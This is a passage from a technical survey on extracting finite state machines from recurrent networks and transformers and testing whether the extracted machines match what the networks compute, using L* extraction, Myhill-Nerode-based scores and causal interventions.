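Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by making the first split much finer. They cut the space along the coordinates in which the conflicting activations differ most, and ten such cuts create up to 1,024 cells. They also supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start, so the search can't stop at a DFA with a single state. They point out that agreement between the cells and the DFA still doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

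### Results on recurrent networks

Earlier methods fixed the cells before extracting anything. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each coordinate of a recurrent network's state vector into equal intervals, and demonstrated the method on networks with eight hidden values. With 50 hidden values, even two intervals per coordinate give 2⁵⁰ cells. When Weiss and colleagues tried this method on their networks, it didn't produce a complete DFA within 1,000 seconds, and the partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states. Other researchers clustered the state vectors, which keeps the number of cells small but requires choosing that number in advance.

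With refinement, Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct DFA for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages and recovered the exact target language from 36 of them within 30 seconds each.

The method was also better than random sampling at finding errors. On strings of letters and balanced brackets, it extracted DFAs correct up to a nesting depth of eight. With random strings as the only test, L* reached a depth of two for one network and three for another in the same 400 seconds. One counterexample was an unbalanced string that a network wrongly accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

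Extraction works less well when a network has learned something irregular. One LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses made no errors in training or testing, but the search quickly found that it also accepted "25.net". L* kept adding states to account for such errors. The last DFA it proposed had 134 states and still described the network hardly better than chance. A large extracted DFA can therefore be a sign that the network never learned the small DFA for the target language.

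Two recent studies extract machines from recurrent networks without L*. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) followed a network while it learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. It treated strings with the same activation as one state, which is safe in a recurrent network because equal activations stay equal when the same input follows. The network first learned a tree with separate states for different strings. As the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge, and once their number was finite, the network computed parity correctly at every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. It still had far more than the two states it needed, and L* would have missed the extra ones because it always proposes a minimal machine.

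Van Rossem and Saxe looked for the same merging in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction. They found it in the attention patterns but not in the hidden activations, so a transformer may reach a general solution without merging equivalent histories in its hidden layer.

Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, moved from artificial languages to real data. A transducer is a finite state machine that rewrites one string as another, such as "run" as "runs". They trained simple recurrent networks on word forms, clustered the activations, and split any cluster whose members had conflicting transitions. For Tajik, the extracted transducer got 93.8% of unseen words right, matching a handwritten transducer, while two older learning algorithms got none right. Results varied widely, and for Tagalog the extracted transducer scored 38.3% against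 77.8% for the handwritten one. Ginn and colleagues designed the training to make states easier to extract, so their results show what is possible when a network is trained with extraction in mind.

### Extraction directly from a transformer

In a recurrent network, each step of the search applies the network's update function to an activation. A transformer has no such function, but the search also records the string that led to each activation. We can therefore append a symbol to that string, run the transformer on the whole new string, and take the activation at the last position.

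Adriaensen and Maene applied the method to transformers this way in the first version of their paper, *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*. They used the final activations of the residual stream, after layer normalisation and just before the output layer. The method requires only a way to divide these activations into cells whose members all have the same output.

They also extended L* to Moore machines, so it can handle any set of output labels. The observation table then contains these labels instead of "accept" and "reject", and L* proposes Moore machines. If the labels for (01)* identify the state, the empty prefix, 0 and 1 already have different entries in the first column, so L* finds all three states without the suffix 1.

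Adriaensen and Maene trained three of their one-layer, 16-dimensional transformers on each language, using 10,000 random strings of 32 symbols labeled with the correct state at every position. Extraction had a time limit of 30 seconds. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. It also includes a baseline score for always guessing the most common state.

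| Language | Strings it contains | States | Most common state, length 100 | Transformer, length 100 | Transformer, length 1,000 | Exact recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | only ones | 2 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| First | first symbol is 1 | 3 | 0.330 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 3 of 3 |
| G₁ | walker on two squares | 2 | 0.341 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 3 of 3 |
| G₂ | walker on three squares | 3 | 0.174 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3 of 3 |
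| D₁ | (01)* | 3 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 |
| D₂ | balanced, nesting up to two | 4 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 of 3 |
| C₂ | length divisible by 2 | 2 | 0.339 | 0.638 | 0.436 | 3 of 3 |
| C₃ | length divisible by 3 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.537 | 0.264 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | odd number of ones | 2 | 0.340 | 0.591 | 0.455 | 2 of 3 |

G₁ and G₂ are walker machines in which 0 and 1 move the walker in opposite directions unless an end blocks it. Liu and colleagues had shown that two layers are enough for these machines, and here a single layer was enough on random strings of length 100.

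The method recovered the exact target machine from 24 of the 27 transformers, but exact recovery does not show that a transformer learned its language well. For parity, it recovered the two-state machine from two of three transformers, although none had fully learned even the training strings. Their average score was 0.982 at length 10, but they did badly at length 100. The search starts with short strings and stops as soon as it finds no conflict, which can happen after a few symbols for a two-state machine. The recovered machine therefore probably describes what these networks do with short strings. The same applies to C₂ and C₃, where every recovery was exact but the transformers failed beyond the training length.

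D₂ shows the opposite mismatch. The transformers scored almost perfectly, but extraction ran out of time on two of them and returned large machines. A random string soon enters the garbage state of D₂ and never leaves it, so nearly all positions have the same label, and a network can score well while making many mistakes on the rest. The search doesn't draw strings from this random distribution, so it probably found those mistakes and caused L* to add states to account for them, as happened with the email network.

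Adriaensen and Maene also measured agreement to catch the first kind of mismatch. Agreement is the transformer's F1 score with the extracted machine's outputs treated as the correct labels. For parity, the extracted machine was exactly right, but agreement fell from 0.982 at length 10 to 0.551 at length 1,000.

### States as directions

Adriaensen and Maene then looked at where the final activations lie. Layer normalisation gives them all the same length, so only their directions differ. Each output label has one direction that maximises its probability. With two labels these directions are opposite each other, and with three they lie in a plane, spread far apart.

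To see whether a state has its own direction, the researchers collected different strings that lead to it. They took the shortest string that reaches the state and added returning suffixes, which bring the machine back to the same state. For example, 0, 11 and 101 are all returning suffixes from the even state of the parity machine. If the network has learned the state, its activations should point in nearly the same direction after each of the collected strings.

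For Ones, First, G₁ and G₂, the activations for each state shared a common direction. Their average cosine similarity to the state's mean activation was at least 0.96, where 1 means identical directions. In D₁, it was 0.992 for the garbage state but only 0.774 and 0.845 for the other two, which the network increasingly misclassified as the garbage state beyond about ten symbols. For C₂ and C₃, each state had a common direction only up to the training length, and for parity the states never had one. As parity strings got longer, the activations became almost perpendicular to the line between "even" and "odd", so the network no longer distinguished the two states.

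Training on state labels already forces the final activations to distinguish the states. We learn more from how closely the activations for one state match across different histories, and from the length at which they stop matching.

#### The symbols that determine the state

In the languages that the transformers learned well, a few symbols are usually enough to determine the state. In G₁, the state depends only on the last symbol. In G₂, two equal symbols in a row move the walker to an end, wherever it was before. In Ones, a single 0 anywhere determines the state, and in First, only the first symbol matters. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that one-layer transformers generalise well on languages with this property. Parity lacks it because its state depends on every symbol.

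The attention patterns fit this explanation. In the network for First, one head attended almost exclusively to the first position, and in the network for Ones, heads attended strongly to zeros. The network for G₂ had a head for each of the last three symbols. This evidence comes from looking at attention in a few networks, and the researchers propose ablations and causal interventions as the next step.

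#### When attention spreads too thin

Even these networks fail on long strings if the decisive symbol has too little influence. Suppose an attention head scores that symbol 4 points above all others. The softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, gives it a weight of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + n − 1)

among n symbols. This is about 0.64 for 32 symbols, 0.36 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000. Adriaensen and Maene call this saturation and relate it to a theorem by Michael Hahn. For transformers with ordinary soft attention, he proved that changing one of n input symbols changes the final activation by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

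The extracted machine helps find strings on which this should happen. For Ones, a 0 followed by a long run of ones puts the machine in its garbage state, but only the 0 distinguishes this string from one in the language. The transformer started to confuse the two at position 54. The network for First started making the corresponding mistake at position 132. For G₂, alternating zeros and ones never push the walker to an end, and the network stopped tracking the walker correctly before position 40.

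Random tests almost never contain such strings. The transformers for Ones scored 1.000 at length 1,000 because a random string of that length has many zeros, and any one of them is enough to reject it. The failure on D₂ came earliest, with the transformer suddenly confusing the states from position 13 on alternating symbols, well within the training length of 32. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that the training data may be partly responsible, because the garbage state was the correct label at so many later positions.

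### Two flaws in training and scoring

Extraction also revealed a problem with an established way of testing transformers. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to predict the permitted next symbols, using only strings in the language. When Adriaensen and Maene repeated this training and extracted the machines, the garbage state was usually missing.

This happens because the training data contains no examples of what to predict in the garbage state. The network makes a prediction at every position, so it effectively trains on every prefix of every string, but no prefix of an accepted string enters that state.

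For D₁, all three transformers gave the same two-state machine:

| State | Next after 0 | Next after 1 | Permitted next: 0, 1, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | A | yes, no, yes |
| B | B | A | no, yes, no |

The forbidden transitions, which should lead to the garbage state, instead lead back to the state they came from. If the input starts with 1, for instance, the network makes the same predictions afterwards as if the 1 were not there. This is the machine for G₁ with different labels, so the transformers had learned the two-square walker instead of (01)*. Parity, C₂ and C₃ have no garbage state, and prefixes of accepted strings visit all of their states. For these three languages, the method recovered the intended machine from every transformer except one trained on parity, where it ran out of time.

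Sequence accuracy, the usual score, is unaffected by the missing state. Under this score, a network accepts a string if it predicts that each symbol is permitted where it occurs and that the end marker is permitted at the end. The two-state machine for D₁ rejects 11 because it doesn't permit the first 1, whatever it predicts afterwards. A network can therefore have perfect sequence accuracy even if its predictions after the first forbidden symbol are wrong.

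The next table compares the scores on random strings of 100 to 104 symbols. Agreement is again the F1 score calculated with the extracted machine's outputs as the labels.

| Language | Sequence accuracy | F1 for the intended machine | Agreement with the extracted machine | States extracted | States intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1.000 | 0.042 | 0.988 | 1 | 2 |
| First | 1.000 | 0.676 | 1.000 | 2 | 3 |
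| D₁ | 1.000 | 0.045 | 1.000 | 2 | 3 |
| D₂ | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.712 | 3, 4 and 3 | 4 |

When sequence accuracy is the measure, the network and the scoring rule together recognise the right language. The scoring rule records that a forbidden symbol occurred, which is the purpose of the garbage state. This is a reasonable way to build a recogniser, but it puts part of the machine's memory outside the network, so no method could find that part in the activations.

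A high F1 score can mislead in this task too. For parity, the transformers scored 0.928 on random strings of about 100 symbols, slightly below the 0.933 for predicting that every symbol is always permitted.

### Is a recurrent copy necessary?

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) apply Weiss and colleagues' method indirectly, to a recurrent network they first train to imitate the transformer. They give two reasons for this. A transformer processes all symbols at once, so it has no state that changes from one symbol to the next. It also adds position information to each symbol, so the same symbol can have a different effect in a different place, which they describe as non-determinism.

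Their transformers are encoders similar to the language model BERT, in which every position can attend to every other. They classify a whole string using the final activation at a special token. The recurrent network, which uses a copy of the transformer's output layer, learns to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string with a state vector close to that activation. For the third Tomita grammar, training the recurrent network to match the activations as well as the answers raised the extracted DFA's agreement with the transformer from 92.6% to 97.3% of strings.

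| Language | Transformer agrees with language | Recurrent copy agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (aa)* | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced, nesting up to four | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The method works well when the transformer has learned the language, but the parity result is odd. The DFA comes from the recurrent copy, which agreed with the transformer only half the time, yet the DFA matches the transformer on 99.6% of strings. It therefore can't be a good description of the copy. The transformer may have given nearly all strings the same answer, which would make it right about half the time on balanced data. A trivial DFA that always gives this answer would then match it, and the high agreement would show only that the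 transformer hadn't learned the language.

For languages that the transformers learned badly, some of the extracted DFAs had about 30 states when a small DFA would have been enough. Zhang, Wei and Sun take this as evidence that transformers memorise long patterns, and say that extraction from recurrent networks generally yields simple machines. But the email LSTM also led to a large DFA, so the size may reflect poor learning in general. Because the DFAs were extracted from recurrent copies of the transformers, some of the states may also come from errors in the imitation.

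Adriaensen and Maene extracted the target machines without a copy, so the copy isn't always necessary. The argument from non-determinism is also weak, because the search needs only an activation and an output for each string. A trained transformer always gives the same activation for the same string, even if the effect of a symbol depends on its position. Leaving out the copy also removes one possible source of error.

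The concern about missing states is better founded. If two strings produce the same activation in a recurrent network, the network gives the same outputs for any continuation. This may not hold in a transformer, because later positions can attend to the earlier symbols. For example, the strings 0 and 1 have the same membership label for (01)*, so their final activations could be identical even though the strings lead to different states. The search could then never put them in separate cells. L* might still distinguish them through membership queries, but the search would be worse at finding the counterexamples that L* needs.

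A recurrent copy wouldn't solve this. If its state vectors matched the transformer's activations exactly, it would have the same vector after 0 and after 1, so it would give the same answer for 01 and 11. It can imitate the transformer only if the activations after 0 and 1 differ or if its state vectors don't exactly match the activations.

The two studies don't show how much this matters in practice, because they used different tasks. Zhang, Wei and Sun trained on membership, where the problem can arise. In most of their experiments, Adriaensen and Maene used labels that distinguish the states directly. In the first version of their paper, they left membership for future work, expecting it to be harder. Running both methods on the same transformers, trained on membership, would be a fairer test of whether the copy helps.

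## Testing whether the extracted machine is the one the model uses

Extraction can return exactly the right machine from a network that fails on longer strings, as it did for parity. To test an extracted machine, researchers first compare the network's predictions after different input histories. They then change the network's internal state and check whether its outputs change as the machine's would.

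### Same state, same continuations

If two histories lead to the same machine state, the network should allow the same continuations after both, and if they lead to different states, it should allow at least one continuation after one history but not the other. Vafa and colleagues turned these requirements into scores for networks that generate sequences. The scores detect networks that predict permitted next symbols almost perfectly without tracking the state, as in their Connect-4 example.

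Suppose a valid string starts with a or b, continues with any number of x's and then one r, and ends by repeating its first symbol. For example, axxra and bxrb are valid, but axxrb is not.

| State | Permitted next symbols |
|---|---|
| Start | a (leads to A), b (leads to B) |
| A | x (stays in A), r (leads to A′) |
| B | x (stays in B), r (leads to B′) |
| A′ | a (ends the string) |
| B′ | b (ends the string) |

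On a string with 97 x's, a network that treats A and B as one state predicts 100 symbols. Its top prediction is always permitted for the first 99, but after r it has to guess between a and b. On average, 99.5% of its top predictions are permitted, even though it doesn't make the distinction between A and B that it needs to predict the last symbol.

Comparing the next symbols after ax and bx would not reveal the problem, because x and r are permitted in both cases. The shortest continuation that separates the two states is ra. Vafa and colleagues call the set of such continuations the Myhill-Nerode boundary. It contains every continuation that the machine allows from the first state but not the second, and that stops at the symbol where the two states first differ. For A and B, it consists of ra, xra, xxra and so on. The network has a boundary of its own, in which a continuation counts as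 allowed if the network gives each of its symbols a probability above 0.01. Three scores compare the two boundaries:

- **Distinction recall** is the share of the machine's boundary that the network also allows after the first history and forbids after the second.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the network's boundary that really does separate the two states.
- **Compression precision** uses two histories that reach the same state, so there should be no boundary. A pair scores 1 if the test finds none and 0 otherwise.

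The network that merges A and B has perfect compression, but its distinction recall is 0 because it allows ra after both ax and bx. Compression detects a different fault. Suppose another network remembers the first symbol for only ten x's. If r follows axx, it allows only a, but if r follows an a and twenty x's, it allows both a and b. Both histories lead to state A, but the network allows the continuation rb only after the longer one.

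#### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for rides between 4,580 intersections. The machine's state is the current intersection and the destination. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters, far more than most others in this field.

| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
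|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three networks learned the map, but the compression scores don't support this. The random-walk network's compression score was perfect when the test used only the next turn, but fell to 0.50 when it used full continuations.

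The scores also matched how well the networks handled detours. When random legal turns replaced 10% of the network's choices, the shortest-path network produced a valid route 8% of the time and the random-walk network 100% of the time. Even the random-walk network fell to 51% when the experimenters forced the legal turn it rated least likely three quarters of the time. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, while one trained on tournament games scored 0.00.

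Compression is a strict test. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and scored the pair 0 if any of them failed. If every continuation had the same independent chance of failing, a 2.3% chance would be enough to lower the average score to 0.50, because 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50. But they found that the number of samples had little effect on the score, which suggests that some pairs fail often and others hardly ever.

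The threshold can also create failures. A turn with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as a disagreement. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids this threshold by testing networks with adversarial sequences.

#### Does a low score mean a broken map?

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the random-walk network's map of Manhattan was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disagreed in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), after examining the activations of a network trained on the same kind of data. They decoded the current intersection at the end of each history in 146 pairs from the compression test. The decoded intersection was correct for both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs whose continuations failed the test.

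The errors came later in the ride. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the histories fixed but moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while the decoded intersections stayed correct 99.8% of the time. Long rides that are still far from their destination almost never occur in training. On such rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and because the network stores 4,516 intersections in superposition, a wrong one can become the most active. In one group of these failures, removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 80%, and strengthening the correct signal cut it by 56%.

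The two groups disagree partly because they mean different things by recovery. A network that sometimes allows illegal turns has not recovered the machine's language, however accurate its map. Beckmann and colleagues make the separate claim that the network contains a good map and uses it. Their decoding result doesn't prove that paired activations agree in everything that affects later turns, but it does show that a low compression score can't by itself locate the fault. The network may have misidentified its starting point, or it may have tracked its position wrongly afterwards.

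Two other studies build on this work. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains transformers to predict their own next internal state as well as the next symbol. These transformers had a compression score of 0.71 on taxi rides, the highest of the training objectives compared. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a test that needs no continuations. Researchers fit the network to many small artificial datasets that are consistent with the machine's states, then check whether its extrapolations are also consistent with those states.

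### Changing the state inside the network

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, requires more than matching outputs. Changing the network's internal state must also have the same effect as making the corresponding change to the machine's state.

To test this, an experimenter copies the activation thought to hold the state from a donor history into a recipient. Suppose the donor leads to state q, and λ gives the output label of each state. If the network then reads further symbols u, its output should be

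λ(δ*(q, u)) for every continuation u.

The empty continuation tests the current output, and longer ones test whether the new state has the right consequences.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which swaps to test. This choice affects the score. With random parity strings, for example, about half the donors already have the recipient's parity, so swaps that have no effect would still score about 50%. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for donors whose state differs from the recipient's.

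The state may also occupy only some directions in the activation. Distributed alignment search looks for these directions by learning a rotation Q, and then swaps only some of the rotated coordinates:

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h_recipient + D Q h_donor]

D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each one to leave alone. Q is trained to make the swaps succeed, so the score should come from pairs of histories that weren't used in training.

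#### Why one swap is too weak for parity

Suppose a network solves parity by counting all the ones afresh at every position. The recipient is 0010, which is odd, and the donor is 1010, which is even. We copy the donor's final activation at position 4 into the recipient, then let the network read 1, 0 and 1.

| | Position 4 | Position 5, after 1 | Position 6, after 0 | Position 7, after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
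| No swap | odd | even | even | odd |
| Machine with its state set to "even" | even | odd | odd | even |
| Network after the swap | even | even | even | odd |

At position 4, the network does what the machine predicts. From position 5 onwards, it counts the recipient's symbols again and the swap has no effect. A test that checked only the output at position 4 would give this network a perfect score, although it never passes a state from one position to the next. The code swaps on TokFSM measured only the immediate prediction, so they could not detect this failure.

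A better test also checks the rival explanation, that the network adds up contributions from the symbols. If it does, changing what attention reads at position 3 so that the 1 there contributes as a 0 should flip every later answer.

A failed swap can also mislead if the state is spread over several positions. For example, the taxi network estimates its location from intersections encoded at several recent positions. Erasing those encoded intersections made the current intersection harder to decode, but erasing the past moves did not.

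Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found both kinds of solution in trained networks. In their task, the network receives 1 to 20 items and a trigger symbol, then must produce the same number of response symbols and stop. Recurrent networks stored a single count, which went up with each item and down with each response. Two-layer transformers without position vectors instead recomputed the answer at every step, counting each item as +1 and each response as −1. All the networks were more than 99% accurate, so their outputs did not distinguish the two solutions. Grant and colleagues also proved that a transformer without enough attention layers has to recompute in this way.

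Beckmann and colleagues tested a transition. They inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In another test, they moved the encoded position next to the destination and checked whether the network's next turn reached it. This worked for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, but an intersection counted as a success if even one case worked.

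Zhang and colleagues applied Vafa and colleagues' idea inside a network by calculating compression and distinction scores from active neurons. These scores describe which neurons are active together, so they can't replace an intervention.

### What a single component can't show

Many explanations of a network begin with one readable part, such as an attention head that always attends to the relevant symbol. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, argue that inspecting parts in isolation is unreliable. They studied balanced brackets of several types with a limit on nesting depth. The limit makes the language regular, because a machine only has to track a finite number of possible lists of open brackets. With two types and a maximum depth of four, the machine needs one state for each of the 31 possible lists, plus a garbage state.

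To choose the right closing bracket, a network must know the type of the last open one. One might expect a head that attends to exactly that bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer doesn't need one. They assume that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. The second layer adds up these vectors after weighting and transforming them. Their argument has four steps:

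1. Inserting a matched pair such as into the history leaves the list of open brackets unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the prediction.
2. Suppose the contributions of the two brackets don't cancel. If we insert the pair again and again, their sum eventually outweighs everything else in the history.
3. After normalisation, the result then approaches a value that doesn't depend on the type of the last open bracket, and the network makes mistakes.
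4. For a network to be right at every length, the two contributions must therefore cancel.

With a suitable MLP, this balance is also enough to solve the task. It restricts only the products of the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, so if a head gives an opening bracket twice the weight of its partner, the partner's vector can be twice as long and point the opposite way. Even a head that attends equally to every position can work, and networks with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy.

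Ordinary training did not usually produce the readable solution either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of them chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not pick out the last open bracket. Across 40 random seeds, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns on a test string was 2.27 without position vectors and 2.20 with them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to one of the forms assumed in their proof, the difference dropped to 0.24, so the variation depends on how much the architecture constrains the network.

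Balance predicted performance better than the appearance of the attention pattern did. Networks that were closer to balanced did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and penalizing imbalance during training improved accuracy at those lengths.

A second theorem concerns any single weight matrix in a sufficiently large random transformer. With high probability, deleting weights in two ways can produce two networks that compute different functions but have the same version of that matrix. The theorem does not show that training tends to produce such networks.

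None of this rules out understanding a network by studying how its parts work together, and Wen and colleagues state that their results don't contradict such work. An attention head with a readable pattern can also do what the pattern suggests. The parity heads in the permutation networks are a convincing example because probes and patching independently gave evidence of an early parity calculation.

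### Reward is not evidence of a learned state

All the networks discussed so far learned from labels or by predicting the next symbol. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studies whether networks that learn from reward come to represent a hidden automaton's state. The main results are for GRUs, so they are only indirect evidence about transformers.

At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the environment chooses at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Because the automaton is known, Allchin can divide the agent's success rate by the best possible one. For parity, an agent that tracks the state always wins when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time when it doesn't, so it wins 75% of the time overall. Random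 play wins 50% of the time, so a score of 0.67 (50/75) means the agent has learned nothing useful.

Allchin trained five GRUs on each of 153 randomly generated automata. In 103 of these, no symbol sends two states to the same successor, as in the group-product tasks. For 86 of those 103 and 20 of the other 50, a linear probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. A nonlinear probe still failed on all but three of these 106 automata. GRUs trained directly on the states learned them almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity did not cause the failures.

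These failures usually came with low reward. The median reward score was 0.48, and only 2 of the 106 automata reached 0.85, so high reward without a readable state was rare. On a task where strings had to end in 1000, however, the probe read the state well even though the reward score was only 0.41.

A readable state may also have little influence on the agent's choices. For strings that must end in 101, Allchin edited the activation along the direction the probe used for the state. In 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, the agent switched to the action the automaton predicts. Random edits of the same size caused the same switch in 4% to 7% of cases. In two of the five runs, edits along the state direction did no better than random ones.

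Evidence on transformers is limited. A plain transformer trained on parity states scored 0.54 on longer strings, which is chance level. Allchin also ran preliminary tests on the pretrained language model Qwen2.5. On a short counting task modulo 7, a probe could read the state with 87% accuracy before any training on the task, compared with about 14% by chance. A high probe score after training would therefore be little evidence of what the model had learned from the reward. In some runs, the reward rose almost to the optimum and then fell below the level of random play, while the state remained readable.

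### Evidence and controls for each claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Control that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine gives the same outputs as the network. | Agreement on long and unusual strings, and a search for counterexamples | A trivial machine that always gives the most common answer |
| The network neither confuses different states nor splits one state. | Distinction and compression scores with continuations long enough to separate the states | Other probability thresholds, and a check for errors that begin only later in the continuation |
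| The activations contain the machine state. | A probe tested on new histories | The same probe on the network before training, or on the most recent symbols alone |
| The current output depends on the encoded state. | Swaps between histories with different states, made before the final layer | Random changes of the same size, and swaps between histories with the same state |
| The network carries the state forward. | Correct outputs at every later step after a swap | Changes to an earlier symbol's contribution, to test whether the network recomputes the state |
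| A particular head or neuron carries out a transition. | Interventions on that component that change the state as the machine predicts | The same interventions on other components and in other training runs |
| Reward taught the network the state. | A probe and edits to the decoded state, alongside reward relative to the best possible | Random play, and the same probe before training |
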